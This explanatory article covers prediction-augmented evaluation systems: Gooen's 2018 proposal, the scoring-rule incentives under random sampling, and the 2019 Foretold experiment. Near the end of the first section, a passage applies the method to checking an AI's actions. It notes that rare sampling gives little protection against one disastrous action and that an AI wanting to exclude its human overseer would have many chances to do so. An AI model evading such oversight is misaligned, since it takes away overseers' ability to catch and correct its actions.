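# Prediction-augmented evaluation systems: forecasting the results of costly evaluations

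## The 2018 proposal and its parts

A prediction-augmented evaluation system (PAES) extends a careful but slow evaluator's judgments to more items than the evaluator could examine. Forecasters predict what the evaluator would conclude about each item. The evaluator then examines only a random sample, and the results show how accurate the forecasts for that sample were. Ozzie Gooen, a programmer who had built the estimation tool Guesstimate, proposed the method in November 2018 in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

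Gooen's proposal addresses a problem in any field that relies on expert review. A funder may want to know which of several hundred projects did some good, but the reviewers it trusts can evaluate only a handful. Hiring more reviewers means relying on people there is less reason to trust, and rushing the trusted ones makes their reviews worse. Gooen proposes that the trusted reviewers work as before while other people predict their verdicts.

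### Judge, item and forecast

In the post's worked example, a reviewer called Samantha scores research papers for quality from 1 to 10. Her procedure is long and thorough, and many people trust the results, but there are far more papers than she can review. So an organiser gives a group of forecasters a list of 100 papers and a month to predict her scores. For each paper, each forecaster submits a probability distribution over the scores she might give, such as perhaps 40% on a 6, 30% on a 7, and the rest spread around them. At the end of the month, the organiser picks 10 papers at random for Samantha to rate. People use the forecasts for the other 90.

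The first month's forecasts deserve little trust, but after several batches, outsiders can compare the forecasts with Samantha's scores, see how far off the forecasters tend to be, and work out how to combine their predictions into one forecast per paper. The forecasters also need to be paid in a way that makes them take all 100 papers seriously, a separate problem that Gooen called tricky but solvable.

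Samantha is the judge here, meaning the person, group or machine whose evaluation the forecasters try to predict. Each paper is an item, and the score she gives it is her judgment. Gooen calls the judge a "judging evaluation subprocess" and what forecasters predict a "measurable", which is the value of an item according to a named judge. The judge must be named because forecasters in a PAES predict what the judge's process will produce, and only indirectly what is true. The post's example of a properly stated measurable is the GDP of the United States according to a particular organisation's process.

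A forecast of the judge's score should differ from a forecast of the paper's merit whenever the judge is predictably wrong. Suppose Samantha gives papers with elegant mathematics about a point more than they merit, and forecasters know this. A forecaster who thinks an elegant paper deserves a 6 should predict a 7. The aggregate then carries her bias to all 100 papers, including the 90 she never read. If her scores instead move up or down a point with her mood, forecasters can't predict the movement, so their distributions get wider but stay centred on her usual score. The centre of a good aggregate may therefore be a steadier guide than any single score from her.

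The system therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge, which is also why Gooen wanted to separate judging from coverage. When forecasters handle coverage, the organiser can test and improve the judging separately and spend far more time on each judgment. With N items, a sampling rate of p and h hours per judgment, judging takes p × N × h hours. A reviewer who gives 4 hours to each of 100 papers works 400 hours. At a sampling rate of 10%, the reviewer could use the same 400 hours to spend 40 hours on each of the 10 papers drawn. The post itself makes this comparison between 4 and 40 hours.

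That calculation leaves out the forecasters' time. If five people each spend an hour on each of the 100 papers, they spend 500 hours in total, more than the reviewer does. The method saves something only where the forecasters' time costs less or is easier to get than the judge's, or where a decent prediction takes minutes. Gooen later returned to how money should be divided between predicting and evaluating in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, and suspected that organisers could spend little on the evaluators, which is in tension with the example of a 40-hour review.

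Samantha may also quit, lose interest or die, and forecasts of her judgments cannot be scored if she never makes them. Gooen expected a considerable share of individual judges to fail within a few years and therefore preferred organisations, if only as backup for an individual, perhaps with a trust or another legal and financial arrangement to ensure that the promised judgments are made. Finding a judge whom several organisations with quite different opinions would all accept is harder, and the post leaves that problem open.

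### Scaling and amplification

Gooen expected two benefits, scaling and amplification. Scaling means that the system covers many more items than the judge could, and sooner, because the forecasts are made before any judgment. Amplification means that the forecasters' work makes the judge faster or better. Some forecasters will learn which arguments and data Samantha cares about, and they could write summaries for her to read before she scores a paper. She might come to trust the best forecasters. The summaries could also make her scores less accurate, so Gooen wanted organisers to handle this kind of feedback carefully.

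Of the two, Gooen thought scaling would matter much more, especially early on. That seems right, if only because scaling needs nothing from the judge beyond the usual reviews, while amplification requires a judge who can learn from interested parties without being led by them. (The 2019 experiment that tried out the idea used "amplification" as a name for the whole method, so the word has two senses in this literature.)

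The two terms echo iterated distillation and amplification, AI researcher Paul Christiano's scheme for training AI on tasks too difficult for a person to demonstrate or judge directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had tested a version of it a month before Gooen's post. A human expert receives a question, poses a fixed number of subquestions to copies of the AI, one at a time, and then writes a final answer. In the distillation step, the AI trains to predict the answers given by this team of expert and copies. Copies of the improved AI then help the expert, which makes the team stronger, and the AI trains on the stronger team's answers. At first the AI answers at random, so the expert is in effect working alone, but later the expert mostly coordinates the copies.

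| | PAES | Iterated distillation and amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | The judge, working at full length | The expert together with copies of the AI |
| What the learner learns | How the judge rates items; the learners are people, possibly with software | How the assisted expert answers; the learner is a model |
| What repeats | Batches of items, normally before the same judge | Training rounds, each with a stronger overseer |
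| Help for the overseer | Summaries and arguments, if the organiser allows them | Answers to the expert's subquestions |

Scaling, then, corresponds to distillation, since in both cases a process that takes little effort learns to reproduce the output of one that takes much more. PAES lacks the loop in Christiano's scheme, where the standard is supposed to rise with every round. Samantha may be no better a judge in the tenth batch than in the first, and the forecasters can at best match what she would have said. PAES also has no procedure for splitting a question into easier parts, and it need not involve any automation, which is the difference Gooen stressed. Gooen did remark that the judge inside a PAES could itself be a PAES, which would add something like iteration, but he did not develop the idea.

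One component of the 2018 experiments resembles PAES more than the whole scheme does. To need the expert less often, Christiano and colleagues trained a "human predictor" on a record of the expert's decisions and used it in the expert's place when generating training data. On five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, the AI learned almost as fast as it did from the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples from the expert, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The "expert" was a hand-written program, so the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split up real questions or whether a model could learn to imitate them doing it.

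### Earlier versions of the idea

Gooen claimed little novelty and credited Christiano and Ought, a non-profit that studied how machine learning could support human reasoning. The simplest form of the idea is in *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano's Arbital post about supervising autonomous machines. Before each action, the machine flips a coin weighted to come up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. If it comes up heads, the machine consults a human. Either way, it predicts what the human would say if consulted and acts on the prediction. Because the human reviews only one decision in 100,000, they can take hours over each one. Christiano said the probability should stay above zero because human overseers need practice and the predictor needs data.

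Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, applied the same arrangement to online discussion. A trusted moderator judges a limited number of comments, and a model learns to predict the moderator's verdict on the others, with help from ordinary users' judgments. Six days later Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, discussed betting on moderators' decisions. *Venire* (2024) describes a similar working tool, in which a model predicts where moderators would disagree and recommends those cases for panel review, so the panel sees contentious cases instead of a random sample.

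Ought had meanwhile run into the evaluation problem while considering how to pay for contributions. Ought's *Dialog Markets* sketches a market in which people and programs earn money for small contributions to someone else's thinking. Checking each contribution could cost more than the contribution is worth, so the plan was to evaluate "only occasionally, but then in great depth" and to predict the value of everything else. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* treats this as a learning problem. Tasks evaluated in depth serve as training data for a function that maps a task's features, such as who did it and that person's history, to a probability distribution over rewards. Evaluated tasks earn the reward set by the evaluation, and the others earn the expected value of the predicted distribution.

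Ought also investigated whether a machine could predict "slow judgments", which take research and deliberation. The difficulty, as Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains, is that if one judgment takes five hours, so does one training example. Ought proposed collecting many quick judgments and few slow ones, and learning when the quick ones are a good guide to the slow ones.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) built two tasks in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. In the first, people gave the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, such as that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds for a fast answer, then 60 more to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. In the second, they judged whether politicians' statements were true, with a search engine and limits of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.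 More than 800 volunteers supplied about 25,000 judgments. The algorithms had to predict a given person's slow answer to a given question, and the researchers hid most of the slow answers from the algorithms to imitate a tight budget.

The results were poor. On the quantity questions, always guessing 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138, while the best algorithm reached 0.098 with all the training data and about 0.112 with about 3% of the slow answers. On the political statements, the best algorithm reached 0.123, against 0.137 for the constant guess. Evans and colleagues attributed the poor results to their dataset. The slow answers differed less from the fast ones than they had hoped, differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models of the day could not use the wording. The study is therefore weak evidence against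 the idea. Too few volunteers took part in a third task, in which researchers were to rate the usefulness of machine learning papers and which would have been the most similar to Samantha's.

One comparison in the study shows, with real data, that predicting a judge differs from predicting the truth. A "clairvoyant" predictor was given every correct answer and forecast that each person would give that answer with full confidence. On the quantity questions, its error was 0.216, far worse than that of always predicting 50%. People hedge and make mistakes, so a forecaster who ignores this predicts them badly even when given the correct answers.

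Robin Hanson, an economist and longtime advocate of prediction markets, published *How To Fund Prestige Science* a day after Gooen's post, by coincidence. Hanson proposed markets in the future reputation of scientific papers. Each paper would have a small chance of being picked by a lottery in about 30 years. Historians would then study the influence of the picked papers and rank them against their contemporaries. Traders would buy assets that pay only if the lottery picks a given paper, with the payout depending on its rank. They could sell these assets to others instead of waiting 30 years.

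Hanson's proposal has the structure of a PAES with historians as the judge, but it adds a check that Gooen's version lacks. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that later historians will redo the first historians' work, and market estimates of how well the first historians would fare help decide who gets the job. Hanson also suggested a cheap first test, in which several teams of historians rank random papers from 30 to 300 years ago to see how far the rankings vary. Gooen doubted that formal markets could handle the number of items a large system needs, and preferred platforms such as Metaculus, where people simply state their probabilities.

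By Gooen's definition, ordinary forecasting tournaments on such platforms are also PAES. Judging them is trivial, such as looking up a country's GDP on Wikipedia at the end of the year. Their forecasters add value only by giving the answer early, while Samantha's also have to predict the result of a complicated analysis.

### What the method might evaluate

Besides scoring papers, Gooen suggested using the method for quantitative risk estimates, researchers' open questions, moral judgments that machines must apply, website moderation, and courts, where lower-court judges would predict the rulings of higher courts.

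In project evaluation, a small research organisation, say, might spend several weeks on each project drawn from a funder's list, estimating how much good it does beyond what would have happened without it. Forecasters predict that estimate for every project on the list. Gooen thought this might be more efficient than certificates of impact, which are tradable claims to the credit for a project's results, but wanted to see trials of both.

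The figure may mean little. In *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen*, Vaniver, a LessWrong contributor, recalled that the site's team had tried to choose a single measure to improve over a quarter and had found the things they cared about extremely hard to quantify. Any forecast would have the same problem. Gooen asked whether groups could formally evaluate such things later, which would leave that problem to the judge. Vaniver conceded that reducing 50 considerations to 12 would already be progress. A PAES doesn't make that reduction easier, but a judge has to do it only for the projects in the sample.

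When the method is used to check an AI's decisions, the AI is the forecaster, each item is an action it recommends, and the judge is a person, ideally with good tools and plenty of time. The judge challenges some of the recommendations, either at random or because they look suspicious. By recommending an action, the AI in effect predicts that the judge would approve it. Christiano points out in an Arbital post that if the predictor is strong, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake the human would also have made. Samantha's weakness for mathematics is an example of the second kind, but the stakes are higher here. Long reviews are the main defence against such mistakes.

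Sampling gives little protection against a single disastrous action, because at Christiano's illustrative rate the human would almost certainly not see it beforehand. Safety therefore depends on the quality of the predictions and on the AI's willingness to use them. Willingness matters because a flexible system that wanted to exclude the human would have many opportunities, and Christiano conceded that consulting the human only rarely does not fundamentally change this.

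## Why a random sample can keep forecasters honest

At a sampling rate of 10%, nine forecasts in ten in a PAES receive no score. A forecaster can still do best by stating an honest belief about every item, however low the sampling rate, if four conditions hold:

- The scoring rule is proper.
- The draw does not depend on the forecasts.
- Forecasters cannot tell which items the organiser will draw.
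- Forecasters cannot sway the judge.

From here on, let q stand for the sampling rate, p for a forecast and S for the scoring rule. If the organiser pays only for drawn items, a forecaster's expected pay for an item is

q × E[S(p, judgment)]

Changing q, the probability that the judge examines an item, multiplies the expected reward of every possible forecast by the same number. The forecast that is best when the judge examines everything is therefore also best when the judge examines one item in a thousand. The incentive to be honest disappears only when q = 0, because every forecast then earns the same reward.

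Suppose the judge either approves an item (x = 1) or rejects it (x = 0), and the organiser pays 1 − (p − x)² for each drawn item, where p is the forecaster's stated chance of approval. A forecaster believes that this chance is 0.7, and the item has a chance q = 0.1 of being drawn. For a drawn item, stating 0.7 earns 0.91 if the judge approves and 0.51 if not, which averages 0.79. Multiplying by q gives an expected payment of 0.079. Stating 0.9 earns 0.99 or 0.19, which averages 0.75, for an expected payment of 0.075. In general, a forecaster who believes b and states p expects to earn q × (p − b)² less than by stating b.

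The draw has to stay secret because a forecaster who knows that an item won't be judged earns the same whatever they say about it. The organiser should therefore draw the sample after forecasting closes, using a method that forecasters trust. The 2019 post *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* calls this secrecy the key to covering many items. It adds that forecasters stay honest as the list grows, provided they expect similar rewards for taking part. Keeping those expected rewards similar turns out to be expensive.

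### Saving on judging does not save on prizes

If the full reward in the example is $10 and the judge examines a tenth of the items, overstating 0.7 as 0.9 costs the forecaster 4 cents per item on average. Sampling also shrinks the reward for effort. A forecaster who knows nothing about an item can state 0.5 and score 0.75. Suppose some reading would move their belief to either 0.9 or 0.1, raising their expected score to 0.91. The reading is worth $1.60 if the judge examines every item and 16 cents if the judge examines a tenth of them. Forecasters still earn the most on average by stating what they believe, but they may not bother to do the reading for 16 cents.

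The same calculation appears in research on peer grading, where students grade each other's work and a teaching assistant checks some of the grades. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) derives the lowest checking rate at which the extra reward a careful grader can expect covers the cost of the effort. If the reading above costs the forecaster the equivalent of 40 cents, q has to be at least 0.40 / 1.60, or 25%. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019), the minimum rate is proportional to the cost of effort divided by the reward, so halving the checks means doubling the reward.

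An organiser can restore the incentive by dividing pay by q. If q is 10%, the top reward for a drawn item rises from $10 to $100, and the reading is again worth $1.60 to the forecaster. The PAES still saves the judge's time, but the prizes cost as much as if the judge had examined every item. A forecaster who averages 0.79 on 100 items can expect $790 either way.

Gao and colleagues found that rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other on the unjudged items, an approach called peer prediction, backfires. Graders can agree on something that takes no effort to see, such as an essay's length, and be paid for it. The organiser then has to check often enough to draw them away from this easy agreement. If unchecked work earns a flat payment instead, a grader's pay doesn't depend on what the others do. For every scheme of this kind they examined, adding peer prediction required at least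 as many checks as the flat payment did. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) is more favourable to peer prediction used by itself. It proposes rating such schemes by the amount of spot-checking that would work equally well, since several crowd workers can cost far less than one expert.

### What ten judgments reveal

A pay rule can be right on average while a small sample says little about who forecasts well. As an illustration, suppose a forecaster's score varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the judge examines 10 items out of 100. The standard error of the forecaster's mean score is

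(0.2 / √10) × √(90 / 99) ≈ 0.06

where the second factor corrects for having drawn a tenth of a finite list. The forecaster who states 0.9 instead of 0.7 loses 0.04 per drawn item, which is too little to see in one batch. After twelve such batches, the standard error is about 0.017, and a gap of 0.04 starts to show. These figures are invented, but the square root is not: to halve the error, the judge has to do about four times the work. Comparing forecasters on the same ten items helps somewhat, because a hard item lowers everyone's score.

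Small samples do harm when the organiser gives a prize to whoever scores best. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out that the top performers on a single question are invariably overconfident people who forecast 0% or 100%. In the example, someone who forecasts 100% beats an honest rival whenever the judge approves, which is 70% of the time. The scoring rule is still proper, but a prize for first place gives forecasters a reason to overstate their confidence. To avoid this, organisers should pay forecasters in proportion to their scores.

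### When the forecasts affect the draw

In the 2018 post, Gooen also considered letting the judge read the forecasts and challenge the most questionable ones. Gooen thought this might use the judge's time better than a random draw, but recognized that forecasters might then tailor their forecasts to what the judge was likely to pick.

Suppose the judge examines only items forecast above 0.8, and the only forecaster believes 0.7. An honest forecast earns nothing because the judge never sees the item. If the forecaster states 0.81 instead, the judge examines the item and the forecaster earns about 0.78 on average. The organiser could remove this temptation by giving a flat 0.84 for every unexamined item, which is what an honest forecaster at the threshold expects to earn. But then every forecast below 0.8 earns the same 0.84, so forecasters have no reason to distinguish a 0.7 from a 0.1.

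Research on decision markets deals with the same problem. In a decision market, people forecast the result of each of a manager's options, and the manager then chooses one. Nobody learns how the other options would have turned out, so only forecasts about the chosen one can be scored. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager hiring one of two developers. The current forecasts give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes that A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports this, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for B hasn't changed. If the expert instead reports 70% for A and falsely reports a lower chance for B, the manager hires A and the expert is rewarded for improving A's forecast.

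Chen and colleagues prove that a pay rule can make honest reporting strictly best only if every option has some chance of selection. Two experts who disagree only about an option with no chance have the same expected score for any given report, so the truth cannot be strictly best for both. When every option does have a chance, the organiser can divide the selected option's score by its chance of selection. If option i has score S and chance qᵢ, its expected pay is qᵢ × S / qᵢ = S, so a forecaster gains nothing by influencing qᵢ. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare this to a teaching assistant who can grade only one question per test. Students will neglect the questions least likely to be graded unless those questions carry proportionally more marks. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters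 don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that none of them is zero.

This remedy is hard for a manager to accept because it sometimes means hiring the developer with the worse forecast, and Chen and colleagues concede that nobody would believe a manager who promised to do that. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid the problem by scoring experts on observable stand-ins for the results. The problem is much smaller for the organiser of a PAES, because when an unpromising project is drawn, the judge only has to spend some time evaluating it and nobody has to fund it.

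The remaining drawback is that rare draws need very large payments. If an item with a 2% chance of being drawn is selected, the forecaster receives 50 times the ordinary reward, and the most an organiser might have to pay grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. If the ordinary reward is at most $10 and the organiser can pay a forecaster no more than $500 for any one item, every item must have at least a 2% chance of being drawn.

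Gooen also suggested sampling items more often where a better forecast would be worth more, so that forecasters work harder on them. If the organiser fixes these rates beforehand, for example by the size of the grant each project requests, the honesty argument holds for each item without dividing the score by the rate. Dividing would defeat the purpose, since it would make all items worth the same to the forecaster. If the rates depend on the forecasts, the division is necessary, but the organiser can still emphasise the more valuable items by paying wᵢ × S / qᵢ, with each weight wᵢ fixed in advance.

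Choosing what to check based on the forecasts can also save work if the selection rule is designed for it. Zarkoob and colleagues analyse students who label an assignment good or bad and earn a reward only when a teaching assistant's check confirms their label. In one case, 80% of assignments are good, students and the assistant each see the right label 90% of the time, and the reward is 25 times the cost of effort. With three students per assignment, the assistant has to grade half the assignments if the checking rate is fixed, but only 18% if the rate depends on what each student reports. The formulas give a rate of about 29% for students who report "bad" and 10% for those who report "good". Students can earn the reward only if they are checked, so the higher rate raises the expected reward for reporting the rarer label and removes the temptation to call everything good. The result covers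 only two possible labels, so it doesn't carry over directly to scores from 1 to 10.

### Objections about pay

A commenter on the 2019 post objected that forecasters who cannot lose money will make only extreme forecasts, because they will sometimes win a lot and otherwise lose nothing. The reply was that under a proper scoring rule, forecasters cannot expect to gain from overconfidence. The worked example supports this, since pay is never negative and stating 0.9 still earns less than stating 0.7.

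The objection does hold for a pay rule that an organiser might easily adopt. Suppose the organiser pays only for the part of a score above 0.75, the score anyone can get by stating 0.5, and pays nothing for lower scores. Cancelling the losses makes the rule improper, because a forecaster can earn more by exaggerating. For each drawn item, a forecaster who believes the chance of approval is 0.7 and says so earns 0.16 if the judge approves and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.112. If the same forecaster claims certainty, they earn 0.25 if the judge approves, an average of 0.175.

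The organiser has a good reason to want that threshold, which came up in the same thread. If people expect to earn something for random answers, they will give random answers, and an open platform ends up paying people to sign up. In the example, a person who states 0.5 every time gets 0.75 per drawn item, and doing the reading raises this by only about a fifth, to 0.91. To subtract the 0.75 and keep the rule proper, the organiser must be able to take money from people who do worse, perhaps from a deposit or a participation fee.

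When pay depends on beating the average, someone can also open fake accounts and use them to lower the average. The experiment's team answered that they had some trust in their participants, and that a larger system could pay only accounts with a record of good forecasts. That would help, but with ten judgments per batch, such a record takes a long time to build.

Finally, the commenter noted that people don't value money linearly, but doubted that this mattered much at the scale of the experiment. It matters more once the organiser divides pay by q, because forecasters then receive a few large, uncertain payments. A forecaster who dislikes risk and believes an event has a 0.7 probability will report a number closer to 0.5, to be paid more if the event doesn't happen. The team agreed that participants also care about things a proper scoring rule doesn't cover, such as their reputation, and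 called the arrangement "decently aligned".

Forecasters' outside interests seem to be the more serious threat. If the forecasts for 90 unjudged projects decide who gets a grant, an applicant's friend can raise a forecast from 0.7 to 0.9 at an expected cost of 4 cents, or 40 cents if pay is divided by q. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) develops scoring rules that compensate experts for decisions they dislike, but to use them an organiser needs some idea of what the experts have at stake. Excluding people with an interest in the items may be simpler.

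### Paying for improvement

Another reply in the thread describes a pay rule that deals with random answers more neatly. Forecasters take turns, everyone sees the current forecast, and each person earns the difference between their own score and the previous one:

S(pₜ, judgment) − S(pₜ₋₁, judgment)

The forecaster can't change the previous score, so subtracting it leaves a proper rule proper. Copying the current forecast scores zero. A person who moves it from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.16 if the judge approves and loses 0.24 if not. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore expects to gain 0.04.

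This is equivalent to a prediction market. Raising the forecast amounts to buying shares from an automated dealer, which pays out on them if the judge approves and raises its price with every purchase. For the logarithmic scoring rule, ln p, the dealer charges according to the cost function C(x) = b ln Σ exp(xᵢ/b), where xᵢ is the number of shares sold in outcome i and b sets how slowly prices move. The prices always add to 1, so people can read them as probabilities. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are summed, so the organiser pays only for the difference in score between the first forecast and the last, however many people take part.

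The rule guarantees honesty only from people who think about one forecast at a time. As Chen and colleagues note, someone who can forecast repeatedly may mislead the other forecasters and then earn money by correcting them. The rule also discourages people from explaining their reasons, since a good explanation helps the next forecaster.

### How much the judge should know

It is hard to keep forecasters from swaying a judge who reads what they write. Gooen hoped that judges would learn from forecasters' summaries, and the judge in the 2019 experiment saw a filtered selection of comments. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) analyses a forecaster whose pay depends on the probability that a better-informed person later states. If the forecaster reports honestly and the later person believes the report, the forecaster should expect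 that person's probability to equal their own on average. Further evidence may raise or lower that probability, but a rational forecaster who could predict the direction would already have adjusted their own forecast.

This property does not by itself make honesty the best strategy. Srinivasan and colleagues use a logarithmic score, under which agreement scores higher when both people are confident, at about −0.20 if both say 95% compared with −0.67 if both say 60%. A forecaster whose report the judge will read therefore gains by exaggerating, in the hope of making the judge more certain. If the judge won't read the report, the forecaster gains by hedging towards what the judge would have thought without it. Both incentives weaken as the judge gets more independent information that the forecaster lacks. Their bound on the gap between the forecaster's belief and the judgment the forecaster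 expects shrinks by a constant factor with each extra piece of information. If each piece is a yes-or-no clue that is right 80% of the time, 14 clues bring the bound below 0.05.

In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same property. The judge arrives after the forecasters and reads all their comments, so starts with everything they knew. If the forecasters are calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, more research by the judge will not change the expected result. If their aggregate is 0.7, a judge who uses only their information answers 0.7. A judge who investigates until the matter is settled answers 1 seven times in ten and 0 the other three. The best forecast is 0.7 in both cases, and the investigation only makes the scores depend more on luck. Gooen concludes that the judge should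 use roughly the information the forecasters had to check that they are calibrated, and need not outperform the aggregate.

A judge should indeed know at least what the forecasters know. A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that people with private information will worry that the judge won't find it. If a forecaster knows of a fatal flaw in a project and the judge will miss it, a forecast that ignores the flaw will earn the largest reward.

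However, this argument for cheap judging assumes that the forecasters are calibrated, which is what the judge is there to test. Suppose all the forecasters rely on the same flattering reports and give projects a 0.7 chance of being good when only half of them are. A judge who reads the same reports will also say 0.7, and the forecasters will get excellent scores. The judge can catch bad reasoning from the reports, but someone has to check other evidence to find out whether the reports are misleading. Gooen acknowledges that calibration can't be taken for granted, and that judges' research has other uses that the argument leaves out. According to Srinivasan and colleagues' analysis, a judge with no independent information is also the easiest for forecasters to sway.

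In the extreme case, there is no judge and a market pays out at its own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at final prices because the replications took too long. The market's forecasts were right 75% of the time, but the traders had expected payment on the real results, so the case doesn't show how people behave when they know no results are coming.

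Shared bias is harder to remove than shared evidence, because forecasters and judge may come from the same circle and distrust the same conventional views. The 2019 post suggests asking forecasters for their own opinion as well as their prediction of the judge's, and listening to those who predict the judge well but disagree with the judge. Their disagreement is useful evidence, but as a commenter replied, it may come from loyalty or bias of their own.

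A sensible compromise is to judge most drawn items quickly and a few in depth, from independent sources, without telling forecasters which are which. Hanson's plan to have later historians redo some of the first historians' work is a similar check. Such checks give forecasters a weak reason to correct a shared error. Suppose two drawn items in ten are judged in depth, and a forecaster has noticed that the true figure is 0.5 while everyone else says 0.7. If the quick judgments would also give 0.7, the forecaster should state 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.66.

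## The 2019 experiment on Foretold

Gooen built Foretold, an open online platform where people forecast with probability distributions instead of single numbers. In 2019, Gooen and several collaborators used it to try a PAES on historical research. They called the trial an exploration because it tested several ideas at once and they made some decisions as they went. They described the design and results that December in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*.

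The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for her "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she checks some of a book's claims to see how far readers can trust the rest. She had published more than ten evaluations of books and papers, so forecasters could study how she reached her conclusions.

### From priors to judgments

Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of technology and industry in Western Europe since 1750, and added one about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She rated each claim's importance to the book's argument from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes per claim on a first estimate, which the organisers called her prior.

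Most of her estimates were distributions over the probabilities, from 0% to 100%, that she might assign to the claim after ten more hours of research. For example, after three minutes someone might expect to end up between 40% and 95%, and an hour of reading might narrow this to between 70% and 85%.

Forecasters had a few weeks to predict the probability distribution the evaluator would give after about 45 minutes of research on each claim. They could see her prior and the current aggregate, and they could leave comments. Each forecaster earned a base payment and a bonus proportional to how far they beat the aggregate, with more weight on the more important claims. Forecasters did not know which claims she would judge.

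Van Nostrand then drew eight of the ten claims with a random number generator and judged them in six hours, an average of 45 minutes each. The organisers first gave her the forecasters' comments, keeping the sources and models but cutting the opinions and probabilities. Once she had an answer, she could read everything and revise it, but she never did.

Finally, she drew two of the eight claims and researched each for another three hours. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave new estimates. In *ozziegooen's Shortform*, Gooen explained why consistency matters with the example of a respected philosopher who gives wildly different answers to the same question on different dates. The organisers found Van Nostrand highly consistent. However, six of her new estimates relied on the same notes, so they could reveal carelessness in turning beliefs into numbers but were unlikely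 to reveal mistaken beliefs.

### The scores

The nineteen participants came from a mailing list for forecasting experiments, which the organisers had built up through other forecasting platforms and events linked to effective altruism. The organisers later ran a modified version of the experiment with online crowdworkers hired through the service Positly.

Each group's aggregate was a plain average of its members' last forecasts. The network forecasters' aggregate had an average log score of about −0.5. The crowdworkers' aggregate and Van Nostrand's own priors both scored around −4.

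A logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident mistake scores far below 0. The organisers compared a score of −0.5 to giving a 70% probability to something that happens, and −4 to giving it about 5%. These figures fit base-2 logarithms, since log₂ 0.7 ≈ −0.51 and log₂ 0.05 ≈ −4.3. They warned that the comparison is loose, because they were scoring one distribution against another.

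On that loose reading, the gap of 3.5 means that the network forecasters gave the right answer about 11 times the probability that the priors did. But some of the gap may have little to do with history, because the logarithmic rule penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose a hasty estimate gives only 1% to the range where the judgment falls. Averaging it with a vaguer estimate that gives the range 20% raises the probability to 10.5% and the score from −6.6 to −3.3. The organisers suggested that most of the improvement might have come from added uncertainty, and noted that averaging the forecasts with a flat distribution would have improved them.

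### Value and cost

The organisers also estimated how much the forecasts were worth compared with Van Nostrand's own research. They took the mean of her final distribution as the right answer and scored three distributions against it: her prior (P), the forecasters' aggregate (A) and her final judgment (J). They weighted the scores by importance. The forecasters' value relative to hers is then

(A − P) / (J − P)

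which is 0 if the forecasts improve nothing on her prior and 1 if they improve on it as much as her own research did. Dividing this by the relative cost gives the benefit-cost ratio. The organisers put the cost of an aggregate forecast at 120% of the cost of asking Van Nostrand directly, and the benefit-cost ratio at 72% or 73%. Multiplying the two gives the value: 1.20 × 0.73 ≈ 0.88, or 0.86 with the lower figure. The forecasters therefore supplied about 87% of the improvement that her research supplied, at a somewhat higher cost. The 73% is a return on resources and is easy to mistake for a measure of accuracy.

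The crowdworkers' value was negative because their forecasts gave the mean of her judgment less probability than her prior did. Their log score was still slightly better than her prior's, probably because averaging their forecasts added uncertainty. The network forecasters did well on both measures, which suggests that they did more than spread out her estimates.

A commenter objected that forecasters had to predict Van Nostrand's whole distribution, but could score well on the value measure by concentrating probability near its mean. Gooen replied that cost-effectiveness depends on how close the forecasters and Van Nostrand each come to the correct value, and that the correct value was itself an estimate. The measure also assumes that Van Nostrand was unbiased, so any mistake she made is treated as correct.

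The cost figure is even less certain. The organisers based it on a survey about the value of participants' time, and left out their own work setting up the trial. In the comments on *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, they estimated that forecasters spent an average of 30 minutes per claim, with a 90% range of 10 to 70 minutes. If all 19 people had forecast a claim at that pace, they would have spent nine and a half hours on it, nearly 13 times as long as Van Nostrand. The 120% figure must therefore reflect fewer people forecasting each claim, a much lower value for their time than for hers, or both.

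Taken at face value, it has an awkward consequence. If a judgment costs c, then forecasting N claims costs 1.2 × c × N and judging a share q of them costs q × c × N, for a total of

(1.2 + q) × c × N

Having Van Nostrand judge every claim costs c × N. At these prices, the PAES is more expensive at any sampling rate, so it is worth using only if she doesn't have time to judge every claim. Gooen considered cost-effectiveness a minor concern here because her time was cheap compared with that of other judges an organiser might want. If the judge cost five times as much, the same forecasts would cost 24% as much as a judgment. But judges usually cost more because their evaluations take longer or require more expertise, and such evaluations may be harder to predict.

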